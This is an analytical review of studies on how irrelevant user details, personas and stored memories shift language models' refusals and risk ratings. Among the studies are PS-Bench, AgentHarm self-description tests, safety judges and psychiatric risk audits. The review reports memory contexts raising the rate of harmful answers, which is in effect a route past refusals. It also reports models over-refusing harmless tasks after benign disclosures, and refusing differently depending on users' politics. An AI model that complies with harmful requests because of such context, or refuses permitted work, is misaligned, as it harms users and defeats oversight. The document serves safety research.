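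A control condition should replace the personal details with neutral text of the same length, in the same position. Zhang and colleagues replaced an image with filler text of the same length. In 4 of the 15 settings where the image had a clear effect, the filler moved the threshold about as far as the image did, or further. The filler made Gemma-3-12B stricter and MiMo-VL-7B-RL more lenient. Yildirim compared a project coordinator's self-description with no text, so any effect could come from the added length rather than the job and hobbies.

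Each harmful request needs a harmless counterpart on the same topic, and the requests should range from plainly safe to plainly dangerous. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) is a useful example, with 300 requests covering ten topics and five levels of harm. A third of them are at the middle level, where a small change in the harm estimate is most likely to change the decision. Guo and colleagues' main comparison uses only harmful requests, so it cannot distinguish intent legitimation from a general loss of caution.

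The model should rate harm on a graded scale, and the analysis should record whether each rating rises or falls. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, added up to 50 medically insignificant details to patient profiles and measured the absolute change in the predicted risk of hospitalisation. The average absolute change is 6 points whether two patients' scores both rise by 6 or one rises by 6 and the other falls by 6, so this measure cannot distinguish dilution from a shift in caution or from instability. By contrast, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) adds up signed changes in log-odds, which are positive when evidence moves a model towards the truth. A harm test could use the same method, counting increases in the harm rating as positive.

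Models asked for a number tend to answer near the ends of the scale, so an experimenter could instead calculate the probability that a model would write "harmful" or "harmless", if the model gives access to these probabilities. Feng and colleagues did this with ten possible diagnoses. The experimenter could also detect decisions that change without much change in the underlying estimates. When Feng and colleagues reordered the evidence in a case, 29 to 53 percent of the final outcomes changed, although the models' probabilities stayed similar once the models had enough evidence for a diagnosis.

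The experimenter should also vary the number of details, how closely they relate to the request's topic, and the stated base rate. If dilution works by averaging, *k* would be below 1 relative to the neutral text and would fall further as unrelated details were added. The estimates would also move towards whichever base rate the prompt stated.

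## Tests of irrelevant information in models' risk ratings

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether irrelevant personal details about a user weaken a model's harm judgments, or to have repeated the classic dilution experiments on language models. Several studies are similar, but those that measured risk or safety ratings all used models released before late 2026.

Research on language models sometimes uses "dilution" in a different sense from the human experiments, in which added text weakened useful evidence. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that a user profile raised the rate at which models agreed with users inappropriately by 7.0 percentage points, but by only 3.9 points after 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation. One explanation the paper offers is that the conversation diluted the profile's influence, which in this case was unwanted.

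*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tests whether irrelevant material, or "distractors", changes four models' verdicts about who is in the wrong. In one set of comparisons, most differences between positive, negative, neutral and no distractors were not statistically significant. Nearly all the exceptions came from two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. But a model could blame someone less severely and still give the same verdict, so these results don't rule out dilution, the weakening of a judgment by irrelevant information.

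In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), a study of human beliefs, uninformative clues in a story often made people's beliefs return to exactly 50 percent, which undid the effect of earlier evidence. These resets became rare when the clues were replaced by explicit statements that there was no information. A direct test using the same comparison in a model would help show whether its ratings change because there is more text or because the text reads like a clue.

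### Hospitalisation risk in psychiatric patients

The largest test of personal details and numerical risk ratings is the psychiatric audit by Panda and colleagues. They invented 50 patients, each with 15 features they considered clinically relevant, such as diagnosis, depression score, hours of sleep and employment. They then added up to 50 features they considered insignificant, in random batches of five. These included eye colour, pet preference and whether the patient liked chocolate. Four models rated each patient's risk of hospitalisation. Each model rated all 11 versions of each profile five times with each of four prompt styles, for a total of 44,000 runs.

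In all four models, the first five irrelevant features changed the scores more than any later batch did. Averaging predicts this pattern.

However, chance could produce the same pattern. Because the audit measures absolute changes, random increases and decreases do not cancel out. If the irrelevant features had no effect but a model's score for the same profile varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, two averages of five runs each would typically differ by about 2.5 points. The measured change would jump from 0 to 2.5 with the first batch and stay there. Scoring the original profiles again would have shown how much of the jump was noise.

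A change that keeps growing as more features are added is harder to attribute to noise. Panda and colleagues tested for such growth, and the table gives the p-value for each model and prompt. A small p-value is evidence of growth.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Clinical judgment prompt | Human impact prompt | Logical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <0.001 | 0.012 | 0.603 | 0.999 |
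| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.954 | 0.005 | 0.673 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.183 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o mini | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

The abstract reports a significant increase "across all models and prompts", but six of the 16 results are not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Eight are not significant at the stricter threshold of about 0.004, which the team adopted because it was running many tests. Only GPT-4o mini showed a clear increase with every prompt. If the tests were one-sided, as the stated hypotheses imply, Claude's p-value of 0.999 suggests that its scores moved back towards their original values as features accumulated.

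The abstract also describes an increase in "absolute mean predicted hospitalization risk". An absolute change has no direction, so this does not show that the models rated patients as more at risk. The audit is therefore evidence of instability rather than dilution.

The models' explanations suggest that something other than dilution affected the scores. They listed each feature's contribution to a score, including −0.2 for liking vegetables, −0.2 for donating blood, −0.5 for being bilingual and +0.5 for having a driving licence. Some of these weights were similar to those for age or even the patient's diagnosis. One explanation cited "healthy lifestyle choices" as the reason for the weight given to picking up litter. A model that reasons this way treats the trait as evidence of good health. That would lower the scores of both severely and mildly ill patients, whereas dilution would lower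 scores for severely ill patients and raise them for mildly ill ones. However, the size and direction of the weights varied between patients, and nobody checked whether the stated weights had produced the scores.

The instructions may have encouraged models to give weight to trivia. The logical and clinical judgment prompts both required the features' contributions to sum exactly, so a model had to account for every feature, even vegetables. Similarly, Tetlock and Boettger's participants found meaning in tennis when they expected to explain their judgments. But this requirement can't be the whole explanation, because scores were on average least stable with the logical prompt and most stable with the clinical one.

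Some of the changes may also have been correct, because the "insignificant" features included exercise, relationship status and skipping breakfast, which could plausibly be related to mental health. The audit provides no evidence about base-rate neglect, because all four prompts included an instruction to exclude baseline risk.

Analysing whether high-risk patients' scores fell and low-risk patients' scores rose could make the existing scores more informative about dilution. The analysis would also need a second set of original scores, to allow for chance. Ratings at the ends of the scale are another problem. *Hearsay or Fact?* points out that a model that already reports 100 percent cannot go higher. Any change in that rating will therefore look like dilution.

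### Safety judges

Safety judges are models that classify requests or replies as safe or unsafe, a task closer to an assistant's harm judgment than predicting hospital admissions. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three purpose-built models. One set of requests had 194 in English that mentioned slang or events from after July 2024, and another had 779 in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. The judges saw the requests with no explanation, with a correct explanation of an unfamiliar term, or with an explanation written for a different request.

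The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe requests that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Correct explanations raised the average score on the English requests by 0.06. Irrelevant explanations caused no notable fall on either set. This is evidence against a large effect, because the scores would have dropped if irrelevant explanations had diluted the judges' estimates enough to change many classifications between safe and unsafe.

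An average can stay stable while individual verdicts change in opposite directions. On the multilingual requests, the judges kept the same verdict more than 70 percent of the time when they received an explanation, relevant or not. A sizeable minority of verdicts could still have changed and largely cancelled out in the average. A small fall in estimated risk would also not show up in the scores.

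The result also may not apply to facts about users. The irrelevant text explained slang, such as "Bombakhalas", which means something crazy that is about to finish. A definition like this cannot make the sender seem less like a typical wrongdoer, so the study tests whether judges average everything in their input, but not whether they compare the sender with a stereotype.

The judges may have ignored the irrelevant text because they already had firm standards for what is unsafe. Their accuracy barely changed when the prompt left out the safety policy. Alloula and colleagues tried altered policies, including one that classed all mentions of self-harm as safe and all mentions of sex as unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the judges changed about 5 percent of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15 percent. They adapted more than twice as well when the prompt asked them to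 sort the same requests into "category 1" and "category 2" without mentioning safety. They also changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words, where they probably had less prior knowledge.

This could help explain why the psychiatric scores changed while the safety verdicts mostly did not. Models are trained extensively on what counts as unsafe, but probably little on turning a list of traits into a hospitalisation score. If so, irrelevant details should matter most for unusual or ambiguous requests. Strong priors can also lead judges to overlook useful facts. Alloula and colleagues cite a 2025 study by In and colleagues in which commonly used safety judges often missed dangers that depended on the user's profile.

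### Harmful sentences in a long list

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser mixed harmful and harmless online comments in a numbered list and asked three small models (Llama 3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral) for the numbers of the harmful ones. To measure what they call dilution, they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences.

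As the list grew, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences, and a smaller share of the sentences they flagged were harmful. False alarms on the extra harmless sentences could explain the second decline but not the first.

The models did not become more lenient overall, though. They flagged about as many sentences as were actually harmful, so for each harmful sentence they missed, they wrongly flagged about one harmless sentence. Dilution predicts this kind of loss of sensitivity without a shift in caution, but the same thing would happen if the models mixed up which number belonged to which sentence.

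The models flagged far too many sentences when they were shown them one at a time. Llama 3 flagged 71 percent of the sentences in a hate speech collection, although annotators had labelled only 38 percent as hateful. Putting the sentences in a list brought the share it flagged much closer to the annotators' figure, but long lists made its judgments of individual sentences less accurate. The excess flagging of single sentences partly resembles the finding by Sanborn and colleagues that people overestimate diagnostic evidence when they see it alone.

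The position of a harmful sentence also mattered, with the models generally finding it most reliably at the beginning of a list and least reliably at the end. If an assistant reads stored facts before a dangerous request, the request comes last, where detection was weakest. However, a list of unrelated comments is very different from a short profile followed by one question, and larger models may not have the same difficulty.

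### Distractions that suggest a wrong answer

Irrelevant text can also make a model more confident in a particular wrong answer. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) created a test called MedDistractQA by adding a distracting sentence to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Sentences that used a medical term in a non-medical sense reduced models' accuracy by 2.2 to 17.8 percent, and sentences about the health of someone other than the patient reduced it by 1.3 to 17.9 percent. General-purpose open models lost almost 11 percent on average with either type, while proprietary models lost less than 4 percent. Reasoning models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most robust.

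The added sentences had no medical value, but GPT-4o had written each one around a term from a wrong answer. In one question, a boy with a urinary infection joked that the plot of a mystery novel was "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". GPT-4o called this a hint and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA. In another, the patient's aunt had a friend who carried sweets because of low blood sugar, and GPT-4o concluded that the patient had low blood sugar. Here, the irrelevant sentence shifted the model's confidence towards one answer, whereas dilution would have spread it more evenly across the possible answers.

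GPT-4o's use of the word "hint" fits the conversational account, and in exam questions it is usually safe to assume that a detail matters. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect, although a similar instruction helped with Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems.

An assistant could make a similar mistake if a stored fact about the user shared vocabulary with a dangerous request. For example, a user's interest in model rockets might suggest an innocent reason for asking about remote ignition, which would be intent legitimation rather than dilution.

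### The wording of patients' messages

Telling a patient to stay at home when they need a doctor is comparable to underestimating the danger of a request, because both errors understate a risk. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote patients' messages in nine ways intended to preserve the medical content. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or receive a resource such as a test. The table shows how seven of the rewrites affected advice about managing at home, averaged over the models.

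| Change to the message | Advice that changed | Shift towards less care |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped gender | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Removed gender | 7.4% | 3.1% |
| Uncertain language | 9.8% | 3.0% |
| Colourful language | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Typos | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Extra spaces | 6.4% | 3.6% |

All seven shifts were towards less care, although the one for typos was not statistically significant. Zewe's news article for the university, *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, describes a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage. The paper's figures suggest that this range refers to how often the advice changed at all. The shift towards less care was smaller.

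A shift towards less care could be either dilution or a general loss of caution. Telling them apart requires knowing whether patients who needed no care were advised to seek more. Most of the rewrites also changed how patients wrote, without adding facts about them. Tone can be informative, since a patient who jokes about chest pain might reasonably seem less ill. A small Llama model made the tone and gender changes, and it may have accidentally altered some medical content.

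A follow-up study of different models found an overall tendency in the opposite direction. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and four other models with ten physicians. The models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the messages often made this more common. Colourful language reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, from 91.7 percent. In cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite, the physicians' average accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while the models' accuracy fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points.

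Some models in the follow-up often recommended too little care for seriously ill patients and too much for healthy ones. Either dilution or random instability could produce both errors. When a model starts out almost always right, most reversals turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If a random 12 percent of GPT-4o's answers had reversed, its accuracy would have fallen by about 10 points, about as much as it did fall with colourful language. Both studies recorded only yes-or-no recommendations, so they cannot show whether the models' underlying estimates of risk moved towards the middle.

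## What a short self-description does to refusals

In the experiment that comes closest to testing how a friendly introduction affects refusals, models refused dangerous requests more often when the user gave one. If irrelevant details made models underestimate harm, they should have refused less often.

Yildirim used the 176 tasks from AgentHarm, a test for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as web search to do a job in several steps. Eight models attempted the harmful and harmless versions of every task under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task. In the second, it opened with the project coordinator's self-description, followed by "Here is what I want you to do:". The third also included the sentence disclosing a mental health condition. A separate model read everything the agent had written and recorded a refusal if the agent refused at any point,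 even after starting work.

The ordinary self-description is the closest thing in this research to an irrelevant personal detail. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model refused with and without the self-description.

| Model | Harmful tasks, no description | Harmful tasks, description | Harmless tasks, no description | Harmless tasks, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 47.7 | 56.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
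| GPT-5 mini | 44.3 | 50.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9 | 52.8 | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.2 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 65.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.6 | 90.3 | 19.3 | 27.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 11.4 | 13.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 27.8 | 38.1 |

(The paper's text puts GPT-5 mini's starting rate on harmless tasks at 11.4 percent, but its table of differences implies 1.1.)

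Refusals of harmful tasks rose in all eight models, by 3.5 percentage points on average. Refusals of harmless tasks rose in five models and fell in none, with an average rise of 3.1 points.

Most of the individual changes are small enough to be chance. Testing eight models at the usual 5 percent threshold gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, so Yildirim corrected for the number of models. Three increases in refusals remained statistically significant: DeepSeek's on harmful tasks, and Haiku's and Opus's on harmless tasks. But refusals of harmful tasks rose in all eight models, which is also evidence of an effect, because it would happen less than once in 250 attempts if the description made no difference.

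### More caution or worse judgment

These results contradict the prediction that an irrelevant self-description makes models more willing to help with harmful tasks. They look more like a change in how cautious the models are.

A shift in caution can also explain why no model's refusals rose reliably on both harmful and harmless tasks. Suppose each model's harm estimates follow bell curves, as in signal detection theory, and the description only lowers the threshold for refusing. A shift large enough to raise DeepSeek's refusals of harmful tasks from 47.7 to 56.8 percent would raise its refusals of harmless ones from 0.6 to about 1.1 percent. That is one extra task out of 176, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

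The fit is worse for the Claude models. A shift that explained the increases in refusals of harmless tasks would also have raised refusals of harmful tasks to about 97 percent for Opus and 93 percent for Haiku, but the actual figures were 94.9 and 90.3 percent. Both models may therefore have become not only more cautious but also slightly worse at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones, though the shortfall is only four or five tasks per model.

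Dilution alone could have made a model stricter only if the model already refused at low estimates of harm. Opus refused more than a quarter of the harmless tasks without any description, so its threshold may well be that low. DeepSeek, however, refused almost no harmless tasks and only about half of the harmful ones, which suggests a high threshold. Dilution should have pulled some of its estimates below that threshold and reduced its refusals, but they increased. This is the strongest evidence here against dilution.

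Base-rate neglect is harder to rule out. If a model normally treats harmful requests as rare, ignoring that base rate would produce much the same refusals as lowering its threshold for refusal.

AgentHarm also uses GPT-4o to score how much of each task the agent completed. With the self-description, DeepSeek's average score on harmful tasks fell from 38.9 to 32.1 percent, and the drop remained significant after correction. Its score on harmless tasks did not fall, so the description had not simply made it less competent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 4 points lower on harmless tasks but refused only one more of them, possibly because the extra text distracted it.

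The experiment has several limits as a test of dilution:

- Yildirim used a single ordinary self-description. Another job or hobby might have had a different effect.
- The sentence that introduced the task appeared only with the description. It makes the request sound more like an order, and could have affected refusals by itself.
- No condition used neutral text of the same length, so the effect may not depend on what the description says.
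- The agents did not rate how harmful each task was, so the log-odds comparison that would best separate dilution from caution is impossible.

The user also appears to have typed the description, so it is a poor substitute for stored memory. Guo and colleagues found that memories had the opposite effect, making models more willing to answer harmful requests.

### Adding a mental health condition

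Six of the eight models refused more harmful tasks when the self-description disclosed a mental health condition than when they saw the ordinary version, and six refused more harmless tasks. None of these changes was statistically significant after correction. The largest was for Opus, which refused 46.0 percent of harmless tasks with the disclosure and 38.1 percent with the ordinary version.

Some larger differences did survive when Yildirim compared the disclosure version with no description. For example, Opus's refusals of harmless tasks rose from 27.8 to 46.0 percent. But more than half of that increase had already appeared when the description gave only the job and hobbies, so this comparison does not show how much the disclosure added.

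Yildirim tested two other disclosures, a chronic health condition and a physical disability, on DeepSeek 3.2, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5. Neither reliably changed refusals or the completion of harmless tasks. The mental health sentence lowered completion of harmless tasks by 3.6 points for DeepSeek and 5.0 for Sonnet. Both drops remain significant after correction for the three models in this comparison, but not after correction for all eight models in the main experiment. The only reliable change in harmful-task completion across the three disclosures was a 4.6-point drop in DeepSeek's score when the user disclosed a physical disability.

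This is weak evidence that models treat mental illness as a sign of danger. Even if the effect is real, stigma is only one possible cause. Yildirim suggests that a model might treat the user as vulnerable and respond more protectively, or that certain words might trigger a stricter safety filter. In either case, the model would be responding to the content of the sentence, whereas any irrelevant fact should cause dilution.

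### Football teams and politics

An older experiment shows how a seemingly irrelevant detail can act as evidence. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) studied GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. They had it write five short self-introductions for each of several groups of Americans, then placed these before requests that it sometimes refused. The requests were for either political arguments or censored information, such as how people cheat on tests.

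GPT-3.5 refused requests for censored information more often from women than from men, and more often from Asian-American users than from other ethnic groups. It refused the oldest users least often. On political requests, it tended to refuse to make arguments that the user would probably dislike. It refused 76 percent of requests for conservative positions from liberals and 44 percent from conservatives. For liberal positions, it refused 40 percent of requests from liberals and 68 percent from conservatives.

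Li and colleagues then introduced users as fans of each National Football League team. GPT-3.5 refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more than fans of any other team. It refused them 5 percent more than Philadelphia Eagles fans on censored information, 7 percent more on conservative requests and 10 percent more on liberal ones.

To test whether GPT-3.5 was inferring fans' politics, the researchers measured how closely its refusal rates for each fan, across all the requests, matched those for openly conservative users. They then subtracted the match with openly liberal users, so a high score meant that GPT-3.5 treated the fan like a conservative. The scores correlated at 0.42 with how conservative each team's real fans are. Dallas Cowboys fans, who are among the most conservative, were treated much like declared conservatives. Rams fans correctly scored higher than Chargers fans, though both teams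 are in Los Angeles, so the model was not relying on the city alone.

This is stereotyping rather than dilution, in which useless facts weaken a judgment. A favourite team is weak but real evidence of someone's politics, and GPT-3.5 appears to have used it that way. Its mistake was to let the user's politics affect whether it would write an argument. If dilution were the cause, supporting the Cowboys should have about the same effect as supporting a team with liberal fans, whereas stereotyping can make the two push refusals of the same request in opposite directions.

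But politics does not explain the result in the paper's title. If the model had taken Chargers fans for liberals, it should have refused their liberal requests less often, yet it refused both their liberal and conservative requests more often. Users' stated politics also did not significantly affect refusals of requests for censored information. The wording of the introductions may explain the result, because two sets written for the same ethnic group produced significantly different refusal rates on those requests. With 32 teams compared, one was also likely to stand out by chance.

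The study included a condition with no introduction, which is closer to Yildirim's comparison. In that condition, GPT-3.5 gave more stock refusals beginning with phrases like "I'm sorry", but it did not refuse more overall. When users introduced themselves, it more often declined by gently changing the subject. Unlike Yildirim's agents, GPT-3.5 did not become generally stricter after an introduction.

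### User traits in newer models

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that the Claude model it tested withheld information more often from users described as less educated. Later work suggests that such effects have shrunk in some settings. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 open-weight models harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text was, along with one of 15 personas based on gender, race, religion or disability. Llama 2 13B refused to give 87 percent of the offensiveness ratings, while the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1 percent. Overall, the personas had less effect on more capable models, although the Gemma 2 models refused more than their predecessors. The models had to adopt these personas, which is different from learning about a user.

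*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) put the user's country in the system prompt, much as an assistant might receive a stored fact, and asked 24 models for help with gaining power or taking it from others. In some requests, the user was from the American side of the US–China rivalry and the target was from the Chinese side. In others, the sides were reversed. This changed average refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. The study detected no difference on control requests that did not affect anyone's power.

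That comparison changes both the user's country and the target's, so it hides two effects that cancel out. When Martorell and colleagues estimated the effect of each separately, models refused more if either party came from China or one of its allies, even on the control requests. Models also refused more when the user claimed to be an AI agent. The odds of refusal roughly doubled on requests about power and rose by 43 percent on the controls. Being an AI may be relevant to whether someone should gain power, so at least part of this response could be justified.

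A user's politics still affects how often some recent models decline to answer. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, put survey questions about issues such as abortion and immigration after short user biographies. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined to answer 25.5 percent of the time for conservatives, 16.2 percent for liberals and 11.9 percent for users with neutral politics. For GPT-6 Luna, no difference by politics, race, gender, age or education exceeded 5 points. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found similar variation between models on Catalan independence. One model answered 56 percent of questions from strong opponents of independence and 5 percent from strong supporters, while another refused nearly everyone. These results show that the effect of a user's identity depends heavily on the model, although declining to give a political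 opinion is not the same as judging a question dangerous.

Whether a personal detail makes refusals more or less likely can also depend on the trait. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), models were about 15 percentage points less likely to refuse a joke about a group when the speaker was blind or a janitor. Claude was 20 points more likely to refuse a joke about bisexual people when the speaker was straight. A janitor's job seems irrelevant to most requests, but it may suggest low social status, and a joke can seem less cruel when the person telling it has little power.

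These findings fit the idea that models form an impression of the user and act on it. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that a small Llama model's refusals of the same harmful requests depended on whether it took the user to be well-meaning, but not noticeably on the gender it inferred. Mentioning an ordinary job or hobby could therefore affect refusals if it changed the model's impression of the user's intentions.

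Refusal rates can miss such changes. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 borderline requests from 280 users, including well-known AI researchers and ordinary Americans. Average refusal rates were similar for both groups. But compared with how it treated the average ordinary user, the model was 7.3 percentage points less likely to express suspicion of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 8.1 points more likely to give her substantive help. It was 14 points more likely to express suspicion of the linguist Emily Bender and 13 points less likely to give her substantive help. Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment with GLM-5.2 and found no significant differences in suspicion between individuals.

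## What stored memories do to refusals

Models refused harmful tasks more often when the prompt included a short self-description, but they answered more harmful requests when their stored memory held harmless facts about the user. Guo and colleagues found this with PS-Bench, a set of 750 harmful requests drawn mostly from existing safety tests. The requests cover hate speech, self-harm, medical crime and advice, financial crime and advice, abuse, unethical behaviour, sexual content and privacy.

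Ten fictional users each had a history of harmless conversations about routines, hobbies, work and plans. Five memory systems (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU) stored facts from these histories and retrieved three of them for each request. Five models answered the requests with the retrieved facts in their input. For comparison, each model also answered using the same prompt template without any information about the user. An automatic detector counted a reply as harmful if it accepted the request's premise and gave details that could help someone do harm. The detector agreed with human annotators on 96 percent of a sample of 160 replies.

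The table gives the harmful-response rate, the share of requests that each model answered harmfully. The range covers the five memory systems.

| Model | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system, by 15.8 to 243.7 percent. The 243.7 percent increase is so large partly because DeepSeek's rate started low. In percentage points, the increases ranged from 3.7 to 21.9.

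Some of the smallest increases could be due to chance. The no-memory rates in each category are whole numbers, which suggests that each model answered each request only once without memory. If so, GPT-4o mini's 23.1 percent has a margin of error of up to about three points. The increases of ten points or more in GPT-4o and DeepSeek are far too large to be due to chance.

These models are no longer current. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran PS-Bench on newer ones, using three of the same memory systems and OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. Without memory, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no harmful answers. With memory, GPT-5.1 answered 11 to 14 percent of the requests harmfully, and Sonnet 4.6 answered 17.5 to 22 percent harmfully.

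Those increases need confirmation because the rates with and without memory in *Beyond Similarity* may come from different measurements, which would make the difference between them unreliable. For GPT-4o mini, the paper's rates with memory match Guo and colleagues' to one decimal place in all three systems that both studies tested, even though the studies report using different judges. But the rate without memory is 2.5 percent in one study and 23.1 percent in the other.

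### The case for intent legitimation

Guo and colleagues attribute the increase to intent legitimation, in which harmless facts make a harmful request look justified. If they are right, a memory should matter most when its subject matches the request. To test this, they added harmless conversations about a single theme (irritability, depression, disease, lack of money or loneliness) to some users' histories. They report that GPT-4o's harmful responses rose mainly in the categories that matched the added theme. Simple averaging of everything in the input would not produce that pattern.

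The theme does not seem to have to match the category, though. Averaged over the themes, GPT-4o's rate was at least ten points above its no-memory level in every category, so themes that did not match probably raised it too. Ordinary memories had already produced almost all of the increase, and the themed conversations changed the overall rate very little. With LDAgent, it went from 28.6 to 29.2 percent for GPT-4o, stayed at 28.1 for GPT-4o mini, and fell from 23.0 to 22.1 for Qwen3-235B.

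The systems look for facts that resemble the request, so some of those ordinary memories may have offered a justification by accident. But the resemblance could be slight. One case that Guo and colleagues use to illustrate intent legitimation involved a request for an illegal modification, and the retrieved memories were about hiking, cycling and camping. GPT-4o mini went along with the request, calling it "a pretty intense project". Such memories seem unlikely to have justified the request, so dilution or a general loss of caution would explain this case at least as well.

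Guo and colleagues also had a language model write 1,986 requests tailored to the users' lives. If memories work by supplying a plausible personal reason, they should affect these requests more than the standard ones. In Qwen3-235B they did, with memory adding 14.1 points on the tailored requests and 10.6 on the standard ones, averaged over three memory systems. In GPT-4o mini, tailoring made no real difference, with increases of 5.3 points on the tailored requests and 5.7 on the standard ones.

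The effect also varied between users. Deborah had lost people close to her and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support. Memory raised Qwen3-235B's harmful-response rate on her tailored requests from 15.8 to 37.1 percent. For Evan, whose history was mostly daily routine, the rate rose from 6.6 to 13.9 percent, and his memories had no effect on average in GPT-4o mini. Evan's history is the closest to details like a project coordinator's films and travel. But each user had different tailored requests, so the memories alone may not explain the difference.

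The evidence from inside a model is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues found the direction in Qwen3-8B's internal activity that best separated a set of harmful instructions from a set of ordinary ones. Along that direction, the PS-Bench requests lay close to the harmful instructions, but adding memories moved them towards the ordinary ones.

Intent legitimation and dilution both predict this movement. Under dilution, any everyday text might have the same effect, since it makes the whole input look more like an everyday prompt. The direction may also measure more than harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and a direction that distinguishes harmful instructions from ordinary ones could mix the two.

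### The case for dilution

The best evidence for dilution comes from tests in which Guo and colleagues varied the number of memories, using GPT-4o mini and two of the memory systems.

| Memories retrieved | LDAgent | MemOS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 25.1% | 26.4% |
| 3 | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 29.4% |
| 10 | 31.2% | 31.9% |

With LDAgent, the first memory added 1.9 points, the second and third added 1.5 each, the fourth and fifth 1.1 each, and the last five only 0.2 each. Averaging predicts shrinking increases like these. With MemOS, the increases shrank at first, but the last five memories added 0.5 points each, more than the 0.3 each from the fourth and fifth.

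Intent legitimation would also explain why each added memory has less effect than the last. A memory system retrieves the most relevant facts first, so the tenth memory is less likely than the first to be relevant to the request. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to add memories in random order or add only unrelated ones.

The increase was uneven across categories. With ten memories from LDAgent, GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 16 to 27 percent on self-harm and from 11 to 22 percent on medical requests. It fell from 52 to 47 percent on abuse, the category with the highest rate without memory. Dilution could produce this pattern if the model's refusal threshold is near the middle of its harm scale and its decisions are somewhat random, because every rate would then drift towards 50 percent. Random instability would have the same effect. The fall on abuse is also small enough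 to be chance, since the no-memory figure comes from only 100 requests.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) describes a related problem called "context dilution". Agents that process both images and text became less likely to refuse a harmful request as tool output accumulated. Repeating the original request and image made all the tested models refuse more often. This suggests the models had partly lost track of the request, which is different from giving too little weight to evidence of harm. Context dilution probably explains little of the PS-Bench result, because the memories there were few and the request came after them.

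### What PS-Bench leaves out

PS-Bench contains no harmless requests, so a rise in harmful responses fits dilution, intent legitimation and a general loss of caution equally well.

The study also has no condition in which unrelated text of the same length replaces the memories. This matters because irrelevant text can itself change refusal rates. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text to tasks from AgentHarm, the test that Yildirim used for the self-description. When they placed random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent according to the abstract, but to half its starting level according to the results section.

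Text with no meaning can therefore make one model stricter and another more lenient. But 200,000 tokens is as long as a large book, while three memories take up a few sentences. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, so part of the change in refusals may come from a general breakdown. The experiment shows that a filler condition is necessary, but we can't infer from it what a short filler would have done in PS-Bench.

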